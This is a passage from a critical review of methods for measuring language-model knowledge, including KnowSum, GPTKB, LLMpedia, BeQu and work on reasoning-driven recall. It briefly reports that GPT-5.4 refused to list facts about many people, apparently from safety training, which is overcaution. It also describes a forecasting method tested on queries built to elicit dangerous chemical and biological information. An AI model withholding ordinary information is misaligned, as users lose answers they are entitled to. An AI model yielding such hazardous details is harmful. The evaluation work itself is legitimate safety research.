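The estimates change some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues attribute this to a steeper drop, in GPT-4o's output, from the number of theorems that appeared once to the number that appeared several times. Gemini 1.5 Flash named more diseases than DeepSeek-V3, but its estimated total is less than half of DeepSeek-V3's.

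Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but most of their own results for theorems and diseases fall outside that range. They scored nine models on both topics under a strict and a loose definition, which gives 36 percentages. Of these, 21 are above 50% and one is below 20%.

### Why the hundredfold estimates are unreliable

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest, and for the reported totals they extrapolated a hundredfold. The limit that Orlitsky and colleagues proved for reliable extrapolation is proportional to the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is about 12 for the 150,000 disease names that Li and colleagues asked for. Even 12 may be too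 high, because names in the same list aren't independent. Eriksson argues that when items arrive in sets, like trading cards in packs, it is more plausible to treat the sets as independent. If the sample is the 3,000 lists, the logarithm is 8. The limit is a worst case and leaves a constant unspecified, so a hundredfold estimate could still be right, but there is no guarantee.

Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. The strict definition of a disease covers only diseases of particular parts of the body, which are a subset of all the diseases in the database. Yet the estimated total for Mistral 7B is 1,723 under the strict definition and 1,276 under the loose one. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the estimated number of theorems is higher than the estimated number of mathematical concepts, which include theorems. Qwen2.5 7B is estimated to have no unseen diseases under the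 loose definition but 95 under the strict one. Because the inconsistencies are this large, the 12% gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on theorems is weak evidence that GPT-4o knows more of them.

Li and colleagues also found that the estimates level off at around 80 times as many queries, and gave this as a reason for stopping at 100. This plateau doesn't show that the model is running out of items, because the formula levels off for any data. With $k$ fixed at 8, for example, the weights on $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ approach 8, −28 and 56 as $t$ grows.

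The choice of $k$ can even determine the result. In a further test, models answered 340 biomedical questions with the relevant documents in the prompt. For each right answer, Li and colleagues credited the model with all the subject keywords attached to those documents. If every keyword appeared exactly once, the formula would give a share seen of 15% for $k=6$, 12% for $k=8$ and 10% for $k=10$, regardless of the model. Eight of the nine reported shares match these values. (This test also doesn't measure parametric knowledge, since the prompt contains the source material.)

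The estimate magnifies mistakes in checking. With $k=8$ and $t=100$, each item that appears exactly once adds about 7.7 unseen items, so one false match that appears once raises the total of seen and unseen items by nearly nine. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a related problem in AI discovery: as a system uses up the easy finds, genuine new ones become rarer, and even a small rate of false acceptances can eventually add more false finds than real ones. KnowSum's checks let some errors through. The most common "theorems" from Mistral 7B included "List of Theorems" (574 appearances) and "Theorem" (279).

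### What one prompt never reaches

Even a perfect estimate would only show how many items the same prompt would produce with more sampling. Eriksson distinguishes how much there is to discover from how much someone will discover in a given time. Avestimehr and colleagues similarly caution that the Good–Turing method measures the variety in one batch of outputs and doesn't estimate how many valid results a system has yet to discover.

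KnowSum's estimated totals seem to reflect the variety of a model's answers more than its knowledge. The estimate is 1,331 theorems for Llama 3 3B and 241 for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. DeepSeek-V3's lists hardly varied, and it named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 attempts. It could very likely give plenty of information about theorems it never listed if someone asked about them by name.

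Clearer instructions and longer lists also increased both the number of items seen and the estimated total, as did a higher temperature and switching off nucleus sampling. None of these changes alters the weights, so the estimated total is not the number of theorems stored in them. Prompts that widen the range of answers can find more items, but each one gives a new estimate of what the model can produce with that prompt.

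Repeated sampling can miss a disease in practice even when the model has a nonzero chance of naming it. A disease that appears once in a billion names has only a 1.5% chance of appearing among the 15 million further names that a hundredfold extrapolation covers, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. The model might still describe that disease accurately when a doctor asks about it.

The outside databases also limit KnowSum. It can't count a disease that the Human Disease Ontology leaves out, so it will miss some of the most obscure knowledge. It also counts only names, which are a small part of what a model may have stored. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it. Similarly, a model's listing a disease doesn't show that it can recall the cause or treatment, and most facts of that kind are links between items, which a count of names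 doesn't measure.

### Forecasting rare outputs

KnowSum estimates how many items a tester hasn't seen, but doesn't identify them. Sometimes a tester instead wants to know whether any of the very many questions users will ask is likely to elicit one specific answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict this from a much smaller set of questions.

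The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. When the target is an exact sentence, a tester can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling, so even a probability of one in a billion is measurable. A test that only counted hits would record zero whether the model's best query had a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion.

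Small probabilities add up over many queries. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

For 100,000 queries with a probability of 0.00003 each, this is 95%, although no single query would be likely to succeed.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain more extreme ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

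$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) = c \log n + d$$

They estimate $c$ and $d$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extend the line. On this line, every tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\log Q$ by the same number. Suppose the best query in a hundred has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the best in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. $-\log Q$ has then fallen by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the best in 10,000 and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the best in 100,000.

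The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution. The straight line follows from one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that distribution here, but they rely mainly on how well the forecasts work.

The researchers tested the method on 19 targets, each a short sentence with information about a dangerous chemical or biological substance. For each target, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

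The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these overall figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with test sets of 100 queries to about 20 with test sets of 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities rather than a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 230.

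The direction of the error also matters for safety. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a set probability when none in the test set had, with forecasts off by a factor of six or seven on average.

Testing for an exact sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which any answer with a key term counted. This required sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed one half. A key term is only a rough sign of a useful answer, since a model could use the right word in a wrong explanation.

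All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, which was true in the experiments because one prompt had generated both. Real users think of questions that the tester's prompt would never produce, and people who want a particular answer change their approach when the first attempts fail. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points, which may not yet show how the most extreme queries behave. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, but a widely used model may receive billions of queries a day.

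Forecasting also requires testers to know which fact they are looking for. It helps with facts that a model rarely produces, but a tester who has never heard of the Boardwalk can't measure the probability that a model will name it.

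## Asking open questions instead of a fixed list

A tester who doesn't know which facts to look for can let the model choose what to state. GPTKB, LLMpedia and BeQu, which share an author, Simon Razniewski of TU Dresden, all do this in response to the complaint that a fixed list measures only what its writers thought to ask. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proposed asking the model for everything it knows about one subject, then about every subject it mentions, and so on.

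### How GPTKB works

The process has five steps:

1. Choose one entity as the seed. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who proposed a system of linked documents in 1945.
2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about that entity, as statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett). The prompt suggests 50 to 100 statements or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. If the model doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list.
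3. Have the same model pick out the named entities among the objects. The town of Everett is one, but a date isn't.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new entity, one layer at a time.
5. Merge duplicates. If two predicates have similar enough names, the rarer one becomes part of the more common one. Two entries for people become one if they have the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their statements in common.

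Suppose the seed is Oasis and a model gives these answers, which are invented for illustration:

| Layer | Subject | Statements | New entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oasis | type: rock band; formed: 1991; origin: Manchester; label: Creation Records | Manchester, Creation Records |
| 2 | Manchester | type: city; country: England; nightclub: the Haçienda | England, the Haçienda |
| 2 | Creation Records | type: record label; founder: Alan McGee; signed: Oasis | Alan McGee |
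| 3 | The Haçienda | type: nightclub; city: Manchester; owner: Factory Records | Factory Records |

"Rock band" and "1991" don't get prompts of their own because they aren't named entities, and Oasis doesn't get a second prompt when it reappears under Creation Records. If another band's list has "hometown" instead of "origin", the merging step can treat the two as one predicate. The Boardwalk isn't in any of the lists, so the process never prompts the model about it, even if the model could describe it well. One more statement in the first row, "first gig: the Boardwalk", would have included it.

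The first full run used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities. For version 1.5, Hu and colleagues used the stronger GPT-4.1. That run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities. They stopped both runs after ten layers, before either reached a natural end.

Version 1.5 partly supports the complaint about fixed lists. Only 43% of its entities were in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, but web searches verified that about 85% were real. If these figures are right, at least 42% of the entities were real subjects that a test drawn from Wikidata would not cover. The statements were less reliable than the entities. An automated web check of 1,000 statements rated 75.5% true and 19.5% false, and a manual check of 100 rated 75% correct and 14% incorrect.

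### What one expansion leaves out

An expansion can reach only the entities that the model names. Suppose $k$ entities are linked to a target, and the model's list for each one includes the target with probability $q$. If the expansion reaches all $k$ entities and their lists are independent, it finds the target with probability $1-(1-q)^k$, as with repeated sampling. With $q = 0.1$, it finds a club linked to three bands in 27% of runs and a club linked to 30 bands in 96%. The method is therefore most likely to miss entities with few links.

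Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested how much a single run leaves out. They restricted the expansion to ancient Babylon and ran it ten times with GPT-4.1 mini, starting from King Hammurabi each time. They set the temperature to zero, which should minimize variation. Every run continued until the model stopped naming new entities. The average run produced about 11,700 statements, only 22% of the 53,320 different statements that the ten runs produced together. On average, 28% of a run's statements appeared in no other run. An expansion can therefore end long before the model has stated everything it can.

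Some of the differences between the runs were only in wording. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that appeared in the first run but not the second, and found five of them in the second run under a different spelling or a slightly different name. Ten were missing because the second run never reached any entity that had led to them in the first, and three because the second run lacked the statement that would have led to them. The model had classified the last two differently.

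The runs also agreed less on obscure entities. About 72% of the most popular quarter of entities had a close match in another run, compared with 49% of those that weren't in Wikidata. The model may have invented some of the entities outside Wikidata, and inventions would be likely to vary from run to run. But even for Hammurabi, the number of statements ranged from 14 in one run to 40 in another.

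Links that run in only one direction make entities harder to reach, because an expansion can't follow such a link from the wrong end. In the first version of GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found 318,000 statements that named someone's spouse, but only 8,000 had a matching statement in the other direction. That fits the reversal curse, although some of the spouses may have appeared under different names.

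The choice of seed seems to matter little. When Giordano and Razniewski started from ten different Babylonian subjects, including a minor goddess, the results varied no more than when they repeated the same run. The choice of model matters more. Runs with three of the five other models they tried hadn't finished after 96 hours. One of these models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had listed 440,000 entities, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-4.1 mini, and most of the extra statements were hallucinated. Once a model hallucinates an entity, it becomes the subject of a new query, and the answer may contain more hallucinations.

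### LLMpedia and claims that nobody can check

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles instead of lists of statements. The links in each article provided the subjects of later ones. Starting from Vannevar Bush, GPT-5 mini wrote about a million articles. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and judged each claim supported, refuted or undetermined by comparing it with the Wikipedia article on the same subject.

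| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects in Wikipedia | Claims supported | Refuted | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The first row covers only ten articles, each of the next five covers 200, and the last covers 1,000. The percentages for claims include only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

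As the expansion moved away from its starting point, it reached less well-known subjects, and Wikipedia supported fewer of the claims about them. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model wasn't making more false claims about these subjects, and that the checks couldn't verify its knowledge. The table doesn't establish this, because a short Wikipedia article on an obscure subject can't confirm or contradict most details, so an invented detail would usually count as undetermined. Even if the checker made no mistakes, the share of true claims six links away could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. In a companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination.

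For 433 subjects in the random sample that had no Wikipedia article, the researchers widened the search to 133 selected websites. They found usable pages for 311 of the subjects. These pages supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6%, and left the rest unresolved.

Saeed and Razniewski also compare the 68.4% in the random sample with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and present the gap as evidence of availability bias. But the two figures measure different things, because in LLMpedia a true claim counts against the model if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, while MMLU has an answer key for every question. Of the claims that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, GPT-5 mini got about 97% right.

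Saeed and Razniewski also compared the first 120,000 or so subjects from each of three models. Only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections, which they attribute to real differences in what the models know. But much of the difference may come from the method. In the Babylon experiment, two runs of the same model shared on average only 33% of their combined entities, compared with 27% for runs of different models. Three collections will also have less in common than two, and a subject that one model hadn't reached by its 120,000th article might have appeared later.

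### What BeQu measures

GPTKB and LLMpedia can't show how much a model leaves out, because they have no list of what it could have stated. BeQu (short for "Beyond Questions") adds such a list. To build it, Giordano and Razniewski selected 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, after removing those with short articles or ambiguous names. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A language model then turned the article and the search snippets into a list of reference facts.

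The model being tested gets the GPTKB prompt for each subject, but the process doesn't continue to new entities. Another model then checks the answers in both directions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{model's statements that the sources support}}{\text{all the model's statements}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{reference facts that follow from the model's statements}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

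The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PC/(P+C)$, which is high only if both are high. In the autumn 2026 version, Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models five times each on a sample of 500 subjects. For each run, they checked 1,000 of the model's statements and 1,000 reference facts. The table gives results for 11 of the models.

| Model | Statements per subject | Precision | Coverage of the reference facts | F1 |
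|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 67.1% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 | 70.9% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 39.3% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.0 | 52.8% | 26.9% | 0.356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 58.2% | 24.5% | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.0 | 37.5% | 24.6% | 0.296 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.4 | 73.2% | 14.0% | 0.234 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.5 | 21.7% | 22.8% | 0.222 |
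| GPT-5 Nano | 4.2 | 82.7% | 8.9% | 0.160 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 0.117 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.6 | 18.7% | 5.6% | 0.086 |

No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 82.7%, while making only about four statements per subject and covering less than 9% of the facts. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most facts, but its sources supported fewer than half of its statements.

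Across all the models, the sources contradicted only 7% of the statements and left 44% undetermined, so low precision doesn't mean that most of the unsupported statements were false. The sources are incomplete: in a test on 100 subjects, 20 web pages contained about 41% of the information in 200 pages. A true statement may therefore lack support, and a model may know facts that aren't on the reference list.

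The checker agreed with human judgments 83% of the time and was sometimes too strict. One model described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line and listed its connections, but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line. Such errors lower the scores, but probably not enough to explain the low coverage.

### Brevity, refusal and ignorance

Several of BeQu's results suggest that a model can leave out a large share of what it knows. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, although the weights stayed the same. The model returned an empty list for 15 subjects instead of 90, and the average number of statements rose from 11 to 23. Precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%, so part of the difference came from the model making more uncertain claims. Reasoning effort had little effect on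 GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose combined scores varied by less than 0.03.

Scores also varied erratically across successive OpenAI models. In an earlier experiment with a different checker, the combined score was 0.232 for GPT-5, 0.453 for GPT-5.1, 0.284 for GPT-5.2 and 0.507 for GPT-5.5. The low scores came mostly from low coverage. GPT-5.2 covered only 17% of the reference facts, although its 86% precision was the highest in the series. A more cautious style of answering is a much more likely explanation than OpenAI's models gaining and then losing that much knowledge between versions. On WikiProfile, GPT-5.2 had encoded 92% of the facts, only slightly fewer than GPT-5.

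A model's caution can also depend on the kind of subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it reluctant to discuss people. A tester who took each empty list at face value would conclude that the model had never heard of those 32 people.

Asking for breadth had only a limited effect. The researchers raised the suggested number of statements for popular subjects from 5–10 to 100–200, with smaller numbers for obscure ones. This twentyfold increase made GPT-5.4's answers only 2.3 times as long. Its coverage rose from 21% to 27%, and its precision fell from 66% to 55%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained a similar amount of coverage but lost 23 percentage points of precision, while Llama 4 Scout's coverage never rose above 7.4%.

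Restricting what models could state had a larger effect. In one version of the prompt, models had to choose their predicates from a short list based on Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. Such a list works much like a fixed list of questions. With it, GPT-5.4's precision rose from 55% to 77%, but its coverage of the reference facts fell from 25% to 12%.

Models also made statements about things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 subjects, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, for which the right answer was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. A tester therefore can't assume that a model knows a subject just because it makes many statements about it.

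### What fixed and open tests each miss

Open prompts reduce the bias from the tester's choice of questions but introduce a bias toward the answers the model tends to produce. In the first version of GPTKB, statements about nationality named American 119,000 times, Indian 7,000 times and Chinese 3,000 times. These counts don't show that the model has little knowledge about people from China.

BeQu also depends on some human choices. Its subjects come from Wikipedia, and coverage measures how much of the existing human-written text online a model reproduces. A fact that is missing from that text doesn't count toward coverage, even if the model states it correctly.

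| | Fixed questions | Open prompt on a chosen subject (BeQu) | Recursive expansion (GPTKB, LLMpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subjects? | Tester | Tester | Model, after the seed |
| Who chooses the facts? | Tester | Model | Model |
| Which facts does the test tend to miss? | Those nobody thought to ask about | Those the model leaves out | Those the model leaves out, and all facts about entities it never names |
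| What else can look like ignorance? | Failure to recall the answer | Brevity or refusal | Brevity, refusal or stopping early |

For a fact that a tester has thought of, a direct question is probably the more sensitive test. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" asks for one particular fact, while a model answering "Tell me everything you know about Oasis" may list albums, members and record labels instead. Gemini 3 Flash answered WikiProfile's direct questions correctly for 73% of the facts without reasoning, but covered only 35% of BeQu's reference facts. The gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of open prompts, because WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, while BeQu's include more minor details. But it is large enough that low coverage is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know the missing facts.

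Open tests also miss rare facts more often than common ones. In a further experiment, again with the earlier checker, GPT-5.4 covered 47% of the reference facts for the most popular 5% of subjects and 34% for the rest. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar difference. The prompt may account for some of this difference, since it includes an instruction to expect far fewer facts about less popular subjects. Testers comparing popular and obscure subjects should ask for the same number of statements about each.

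Each kind of test can find some of what the other misses. An expansion might reach the Boardwalk through another Manchester band, even if the model's list for Oasis leaves the club out. The tester would then know about the club and could ask directly which bands first played there. Saeed and Razniewski suggest a combination of this kind, in which testers follow an open article with questions about single facts on the same subject. Combining the tests still wouldn't find a club that appears in none of the model's lists and that the tester has never heard of.

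## Prompts and reasoning that bring out less common associations

A tester can make a model more likely to give a less common answer by switching on reasoning mode, having it state related facts first, or asking for several answers. These methods can also introduce new errors. Researchers have also trained models to recall more of what they have stored, but this changes the weights, so the tester is then testing a slightly different model.

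### Reasoning on and off

Reasoning recovered about half of the facts that the stronger models tested on WikiProfile had encoded but couldn't recall directly, though on ElephantBench it helped some models far more than others. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with simple questions that don't need working out. They used three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how well the model uses what it has stored.

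The study used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions questions followed four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" and "What music label is [X] represented by?", chosen because they have too many possible answers for guessing to work well. Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode.

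Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts, for all three models on both sets. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled. The gap between results with and without reasoning often widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas it should shrink if reasoning only made likely answers more likely. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. However, an answer that doesn't appear in a hundred attempts could still have a chance as high as 3% on each attempt, so some of these answers might appear without reasoning in a few hundred more.

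To summarise the effect, they averaged the relative improvement over all values of $k$, giving more weight to larger ones:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\, g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

Here $g_k$ is the percentage by which reasoning raised pass@k. The result for 100 attempts gets 100 times the weight of the result for one. Weaker models gained more by this measure, partly because it uses relative improvement, which makes a rise from 10% to 15% count for more than a rise from 40% to 50%.

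The gains from reasoning don't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact, and reasoning did not clearly help more with the questions labelled as complex. There were few of those, so the comparison is imprecise.

### Extra computation

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before an answer gives it more computation. To test whether the extra computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The share of single answers that were correct rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

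With its real reasoning, the model got 27.9% right on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, using slightly smaller versions of both sets. However it would have done on the missing questions, the empty phrase must account for at least 60% of the gain from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had many attempts. In that case, no amount of repeating the phrase matched real reasoning.

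Some of the improvement may come from reasoning mode itself, because training may have made the model better at answering with reasoning on. To test this, the researchers tried reasoning mode with the phrase written only once. Repeating the phrase did consistently better, so length does help. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of repetition and declined at 4,096 and beyond.

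In one example, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the right year, with reasoning on. Its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 when given the repeated phrase, but it answered incorrectly when given the single phrase.

Other experiments with meaningless text give mixed results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer helped open-weight models on tasks such as adding two numbers they had to recall. The same text before the question didn't help. In *Think Fast* (2026), counting sequences of up to 1,000 numbers had practically no effect across a range of benchmarks. These sequences also came after the question, so placement can't explain the difference. Repeating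 the question helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models moderately, so a tester who can't switch reasoning on may do better to try that first.

### Stating related facts first

The reasoning Gekhman and colleagues examined listed possible answers and facts on the same topic more often than it contained step-by-step deductions, which were rare. They suggest that stating related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call *factual priming*.

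To test this, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed facts that were already in the question and any that identified the right answer or the model's own answer as the answer. They then gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked the question again with reasoning off. For comparison, they gave it a meaningless list of similar length.

The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text and recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that full reasoning produced. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the list of facts, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it had with full reasoning, using far less text.

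For example, without reasoning the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev, but with meaningless text of the same length it named the seventh king. This case is unusually favourable because, after a list of nine kings, the model only has to add the next name.

The lists may also have helped by giving hints. Facts could include the right answer as long as they didn't link it to the question, which makes the task closer to recognition than to recall. When the researchers removed every fact that included the right answer, the benefit shrank but remained considerable. The remaining facts still came from reasoning in which the model may already have settled on an answer, so they could hint at that answer without naming it. Asking a model for related facts before it has considered the question might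 therefore help less.

Gekhman and colleagues compare factual priming to spreading activation, a theory of human memory that the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus set out in 1975. According to the theory, thinking of one concept partly activates related concepts, which makes them easier to retrieve. For example, thinking of Manchester might make it easier to remember the name of a club there.

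The comparison is useful for designing prompts, but the experiment shows only that a model answers better when the prompt contains relevant text. The researchers didn't measure whether recalling one fact activates others inside the model, so the results don't show that models have a similar mechanism. The relevant text also stays in the prompt in full, whereas a person has to hold a reminder in memory.

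### When the related facts are false

A model may invent the related facts, and a false one could lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in all 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the stated facts were true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

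These gaps exaggerate the effect, because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. A better comparison comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept only some of the reasoning for each question:

| Reasoning kept for each question | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
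| Only reasoning whose stated facts are all true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Requiring reasoning to contain facts produced a gain, and discarding reasoning with false facts added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points to it. Gekhman and colleagues also compared true and false reasoning question by question. They fitted a line with a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean that false facts had no effect. But they included questions with as few as ten examples of each kind, and random error in the rates would push the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm.

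False facts and wrong answers may also have a common cause. A model that confuses two musicians will probably get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Researchers could measure the harm directly by inserting false facts into otherwise sound reasoning. The checks are less reliable for rare subjects, because the checker was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence. A true fact that isn't online would therefore count as invented.

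### Training models to recall more

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning first. They rewarded only right answers and removed any test question about a fact that was also in the training questions. The table gives average accuracy for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

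| Question set | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 55.9% | 57.3% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 24.8% | 26.2% | 39.1% |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 20.5% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA (very difficult questions) | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches their results only if SimpleQA is included. Without SimpleQA, the average is about 36%. They suggest that training failed on SimpleQA because the models so rarely gave a correct answer that could be rewarded.

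The gains are least convincing for rare facts. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers produced a gain about 80% as large as reinforcement learning did. PopQA covers only 16 types of relation, so either kind of training could teach a model which answers are common for each type and improve its guesses, even with repeated facts removed from the test.

The evidence that training brought out stored facts is better on Natural Questions. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question that the models had got wrong. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in those samples, and about 84% of the time when it had appeared at least 65 times. The trained models were about as likely to find the right answer in one or two attempts as the original models were in 16 or 32, but the gap between them had narrowed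 substantially by 256 attempts. Training therefore seems mainly to have raised the probability of answers that the models could already produce occasionally.

The trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the questions whose correct answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had stored some of these facts. That is plausible, but the models may also have become better at guessing.

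Reinforcement learning can also train the reasoning that comes before an answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four reasoning models, which raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

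Ma and Hewitt also took inspiration from spreading activation, but the trained model's reasoning didn't explore related ideas clearly better. Often it just reached the right answer earlier. They describe how to elicit this richer retrieval as an open problem.

Another approach has the model imitate a search engine. In *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a search query and then writes the results from memory, repeating this as needed before answering. Even before further training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 81.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, almost the same as the 81.4% for a model with 70 billion. So many attempts leave room for lucky guesses, and Fan and colleagues found that majority voting did not reliably pick out the right answers. They then trained models to do this kind of search better, and report that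 the results beat earlier methods that had used real search engines in training. In *RING* (2026), a model memorises a collection of documents and is then rewarded for writing out the most relevant passages before it answers.

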